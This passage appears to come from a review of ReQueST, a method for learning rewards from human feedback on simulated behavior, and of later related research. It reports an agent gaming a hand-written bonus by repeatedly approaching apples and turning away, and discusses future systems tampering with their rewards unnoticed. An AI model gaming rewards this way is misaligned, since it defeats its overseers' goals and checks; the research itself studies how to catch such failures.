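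Some tasks have no strip to penalize. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it is lost almost at once. One remedy is to let the simulator learn from dropped plastic cups, in the hope that it generalizes to porcelain. Another is to rely on the reward model favoring a closed gripper so strongly that the agent may never come near to dropping the cup. This second remedy would not have been enough in the arena with the blocks, which lay on the way to the apples.

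Collecting enough data may also be a problem. Twenty people could share the exploring because anyone can steer through an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely. Aerobatics would also require recordings of the maneuvers themselves, since recordings of ordinary flight would not show how the aircraft behaves in them.

### What went wrong in the learned simulator

The dynamics model was good enough for people to give useful feedback, but it had visible faults. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved. In long predictions, the scene sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colors, and the predicted reward fluctuated with it. More data helped, but a model trained on 100,000 recordings still had these faults, and Rahtz and colleagues suspected that its architecture was the main limit.

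Poor image quality also affected the labels, because the contractor had instructions to sketch zero for any clip too blurry to follow, the same value as for a view with nothing of interest. A hazard that the simulator rendered too badly to recognize would therefore have counted as neutral.

A different failure came from a bonus rule that the researchers wrote by hand. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best strategy was to stand next to one. To make the agent eat the apple, the researchers added 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an eaten apple vanished. The agent sometimes collected the bonus without eating the apple, by walking up to it, turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again.

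This is ordinary reward hacking, the kind that ReQueST's high-reward queries are supposed to expose. But the query search maximized only the network's predicted reward. The agent was also pursuing the bonus, which the search left out, and it found a loophole there.

Rahtz and colleagues also had trouble telling good reward models from bad ones. A model's error on sketches held back from training did not predict the agent's performance well, partly because the sketched clips did not necessarily cover the states the agent would reach. They chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena and seeing which did best, and acknowledged that nobody could do this in a real-world task. This reliance on real trials weakens the claim to safety before deployment, because some of the selection took place after agents had acted. The count of training accidents leaves out those trial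 runs.

Ideally, a developer would run the finished agent in the learned simulator and watch for accidents. The simulator would have to stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment. The 2022 models did neither, so developers could establish the agents' safety only by deploying them. Simulators are much better now. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video model to find unsafe robot behavior that they then reproduced on real hardware.

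### When people cannot recognize the danger

Even with a perfect simulator, ReQueST would still depend on the judgment of the person watching the clips. Anyone can see that an agent is about to walk off a platform, but Reddy and colleagues point to harder cases, such as managing a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. In those cases, a decision's effects may take a long time to appear, and a person may be unable to judge the behavior at all.

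Rahtz and colleagues think that people can probably recognize the unsafe states in tasks of current practical interest. They are less confident about future systems, especially about tampering. The contractors could easily see the red blocks and knew that touching them was wrong. A more capable system might tamper with its reward in a way that no one would notice, and people would then give its clips good labels.

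Both groups propose combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate difficult work. These include recursive reward modeling, from the 2018 agenda, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer with AI help. Rahtz and colleagues add debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. Neither group tested any of these methods with ReQueST. They could help a person notice a danger in a clip, but only if the simulator had generated that danger.

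## What later research has used or extended the idea?

Later researchers have mostly used the parts of ReQueST separately. Some ask for judgments of simulated behavior, some have built much better simulators, and some search for behavior that a reward model wrongly scores as good. Not all of this work builds on ReQueST, and the paper on one of the most similar methods does not cite it.

### Comparing simulated plans

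*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most systems that learn from human feedback still ask about behavior the agent has already carried out. It lists generating trajectories specifically to make the questions more informative as a direction for future research, but notes that the agent may then have to visit bad states to learn about the reward. Simulated queries avoid this problem as long as the simulator is accurate. The survey also cites Rahtz and colleagues for their reward sketches when it discusses types of feedback.

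*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) cites ReQueST and describes MoP-RL, a method that shares much of its design. Both methods fit a dynamics model and use human feedback on simulated behavior. In MoP-RL, the person only picks the better of two trajectories, which is less work than labeling every step, as ReQueST requires. Reddy and colleagues had mentioned that comparisons could replace their labels.

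ReQueST runs a separate search for each query. MoP-RL takes its queries from the planning that the agent does anyway:

1. The planner draws a batch of action sequences and uses the dynamics model to predict where each one leads.
2. It scores the results with the current reward model, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, and keeps the best.
3. It draws a new batch that resembles the best ones, and repeats.

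Early batches contain a lot of clumsy behavior, while later ones contain behavior that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues draw on all the batches and ask about the pairs that should be most informative about the reward. The late batches serve part of the same purpose as ReQueST's high-reward queries, because they let a person see and correct what the reward model scores highly. MoP-RL has no counterpart to ReQueST's low-reward queries.

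MoP-RL and ReQueST both use the reward learned so far to create better queries throughout training, though Liu and colleagues list this as another difference between them. ReQueST does it by retraining the reward model between rounds. A more important difference is that MoP-RL's agent acts in the real environment during training, guided by an unfinished reward model, which gives up ReQueST's main safety advantage.

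Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without a dynamics model. In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons each, MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 random episodes to learn the dynamics, and PEBBLE had used only 150 to explore, for totals of 1,030 and 350. MoP-RL needs fewer episodes overall only if several users share the dynamics model, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

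When the agent's input was images of the maze, MoP-RL did better than PEBBLE even by the total count. It succeeded in 25 percent of attempts after 2,800 episodes, or 69 percent with ten demonstrations as well, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300 episodes. A program that made no mistakes answered all the questions. Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work.

### When the simulator is unsure

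Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the ReQueST paper, later worked on a method that builds its questions from existing recordings instead of a simulator. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) select informative clips from the recordings and ask which of two is better. The clips are real, so they contain no simulation errors, and nobody has to act in the environment to make new ones. But if no recording shows a robot near a staircase, the method can't be used to ask about the stairs.

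Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) returned to simulation in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Sim-OPRL, closely resembles ReQueST, though the paper does not cite it. Sim-OPRL is meant for tasks such as intensive care, where hospitals have records of past treatments but cannot let an agent experiment on patients. It trains five dynamics models on the records and five reward models on the comparisons collected so far. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would do best if that model were right. It then simulates these policies and selects for comparison the two trajectories on which the reward models disagree most.

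Sim-OPRL's method of choosing queries is similar to ReQueST's uncertainty query, but it considers only behavior that might be the best. It is designed to avoid asking about low-reward behavior, whereas ReQueST looks for such behavior to learn what is unsafe.

Sim-OPRL handles the simulator's mistakes differently too. When it chooses the final policy, it replaces the predicted reward with a more cautious value:

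$$\text{cautious reward} = \hat{R} - \alpha D - \beta E$$

Here *D* is the largest disagreement between the reward models about a step, and *E* is the largest disagreement between the dynamics models. The weights α and β set how cautious the agent is. The penalty for disagreement between dynamics models also applies to the policies that generate the questions.

Penalizing disagreement between simulators can catch some mistakes that ReQueST's realism term would miss. If five simulators have trained only on flat floors, their predictions may differ once a robot goes over the top of a staircase. The penalty would keep the robot away, even though nobody had labeled the stairs as dangerous. It would also keep the robot out of a harmless corridor that was missing from the recordings. If all five simulators predict more flat floor, there is no penalty and the robot may still fall.

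Pace and colleagues also worked out how simulator errors affect the number of questions. Let ε be how far short of the best possible performance the agent may fall, and let ε_T be the shortfall that simulator errors would cause even if the agent knew the true reward. The number of comparisons needed, *N*, then grows roughly as

$$N \propto \frac{1}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2}$$

For example, an agent might be allowed to fall 20 points short. If simulator errors account for 10 of those points, the agent needs about four times as many comparisons as it would with a perfect simulator. If they account for 15, it needs about 16 times as many. Once they account for all 20, the formula no longer guarantees success with any number of comparisons. A better simulator therefore saves human time and makes the clips easier to judge.

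Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL against a method that chooses uncertain clips from recordings, as Shin and colleagues do, and against one that could act in the real environment. They counted the comparisons each method needed to get within 20 points of the best performance, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Recorded clips | Simulated clips (Sim-OPRL) | Clips from acting in the environment |
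|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In every task, learning from simulated clips took fewer comparisons than learning from recorded ones. In the sepsis task, acting in the environment cut the number by another two-thirds, partly because the agent could improve its dynamics model as it went. Each task's true reward function supplied the answers, so the experiments didn't test how well doctors could judge simulated patients.

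### Choosing questions that matter

Sim-OPRL follows a line of work that aims to find a good policy instead of learning the reward accurately everywhere. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a robot that collects food but can make only four moves. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to reduce uncertainty about every reward would ask about all four foods.

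This reduces the number of questions needed when the robot will work in the place where it learned. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting reward model may not generalize well to other environments. If the robot starts somewhere else, for example, the pear may be within reach. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the test environment was unknown, so they had more reason to ask about places the agent seldom visits. Lindner and colleagues do not cite ReQueST, and they assume that acting in the environment takes few resources.

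In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) compared their method with an adapted version of ReQueST. An agent watched one demonstration of someone arranging shapes on a flat surface, then had to reach the same goal from a different starting layout. One demonstration fits many goals; if a triangle ends up to the left of a circle, for example, the person may have wanted it on the left or just nearby.

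The GEM method proposes a new hypothesis about the reward, such as that only the distance between a triangle and a circle matters. It looks for an arrangement that scores high under the new hypothesis and low under the old one, then asks a person whether that arrangement is acceptable. If the person says yes, GEM can rotate the pair of shapes in its training examples to produce many more examples with the same reward. It therefore learns much more from one answer than from the label for a single state.

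ReQueST started from the same demonstration and used the same type of reward network, but did not learn a reward that generalized across the eight tasks with simulated answers. In a ninth task, three people answered 30 questions for each method, and GEM again did much better. This is fair evidence that ReQueST's general-purpose questions are inefficient when a designer knows the form of the goal. The task was only to arrange shapes, so it did not test safety. GEM also moves the objects into each arrangement before asking about it, so it would be unsuitable where a bad arrangement could do harm.

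### Better simulators

In the 2022 test by Rahtz and colleagues, long simulated clips sometimes became a jumble of colors. Small errors in one predicted frame affect the next, so they tend to grow. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, whose training objective is designed to keep errors from accumulating. Like ReQueST's image simulators, Dreamer 4 compresses video frames and predicts how the compressed version changes after each action.

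Dreamer 4's simulator also learned from far more data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that it was trained on 2,500 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Rahtz and colleagues had about 46 hours (about 10 million frames at roughly 60 per second). According to the overview, Dreamer 4's simulator is accurate enough to train a policy entirely on simulated experience. The policy first learns to copy the human players, then improves by trial and error inside the simulator.

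Dreamer 4 makes ReQueST's last stage, using a learned simulator to obtain an agent, much more practical than it was in 2019. But Dreamer 4's rewards come from information stored with the Minecraft recordings, not from people judging simulated accidents. According to the overview, the new simulator is also slower to sample from. That would be a problem for ReQueST, which has to simulate many versions of a trajectory to find one worth asking people about.

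*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, from Google DeepMind, comes closer to ReQueST's concern with danger. The researchers edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then used the Veo video model to simulate what the robot would do. They filtered the scenes with a language model and focused on cases where the instruction sounds harmless and only the robot's behavior shows whether it is safe. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the simulated robot's gripper touched a person's hand. The robot also behaved unsafely when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props.

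Editing the first image lets researchers create a starting scene, such as a hand under a gripper, without staging it in real life. In ReQueST's Car Racing experiment, by contrast, every clip had to start from a real frame. The video model still has to predict correctly what happens next, and the model that Xu, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned only on successes often failed to do this.

The Veo study looks for faults in existing robot policies. ReQueST would have a person label the same clips and use the labels to train a reward model before there was a policy to test. The two approaches could in principle be combined, but neither Dreamer 4 nor the Veo study did so. Rahtz and colleagues had named a real-world task such as robotics as an important next test for ReQueST, but none of the later studies described above ran the full method on a physical robot.

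### Looking for reward errors in text

Developers also train language models on learned rewards, which likewise give high scores to some answers that aren't good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that searches for such answers and uses them to correct the reward model.

Adv-RM searches for an answer that one reward model scores above an ordinary answer to the same prompt, but whose score is highly uncertain when a second reward model is considered. Such an answer is probably unlike anything in the training data, and probably bad. Adv-RM adds both answers to the data, with the ordinary one marked as better. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer found such answers, though a different kind of search might still have found errors.

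ReQueST searches for high reward and high uncertainty in separate queries, although Reddy and colleagues noted that one query could combine several criteria. Adv-RM searches for both at once, which makes sense because no person checks the result. A high score alone could mean that the answer is good, so the method needs uncertainty as a sign that the score is wrong.

Replacing the person saves human labor but allows two kinds of error. An unusual answer that really is better goes into the data as a bad example. And if both reward models confidently overrate the same bad answer, Adv-RM does not reject it, because the uncertainty is low. ReQueST's high-reward queries can catch this second kind of error because a person checks them.

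Text doesn't require a physical dynamics model. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is simply the text with that token added. The person therefore reads exactly what the model would have written, without errors like the blurred frames and disappearing apples in the 2022 test. A search could still produce gibberish that no model would write in practice, so it may need something like ReQueST's realism term to keep answers readable.

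The search also has to change for text, because ReQueST's gradient-based search relies on small adjustments to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so a text search has to choose among separate tokens or train a model to produce high-scoring answers.

Language models can also supply the imagined behavior for training other agents. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), a language model takes the better of two recorded trajectories and writes an improved one from the same starting point, and the reward model is trained to prefer the written version. In the paper's experiments, these trajectories helped even when they were physically impossible, much as impossible jumps across the map did no harm in ReQueST's navigation task. But the language model both invents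 the behavior and, in effect, labels it, so if it gets the goal wrong, no person sees the trajectory and corrects it.

Text has less of an advantage when a language model acts on the world. In Leike and Reddy's example, an assistant might write an embarrassing email to its user's boss. A person can judge that draft before the assistant sends it, without a simulator. But if the assistant runs a command that deletes files or starts a payment, the text of the command may look harmless, and judging it again requires a model of the environment to predict what the computer will do next.
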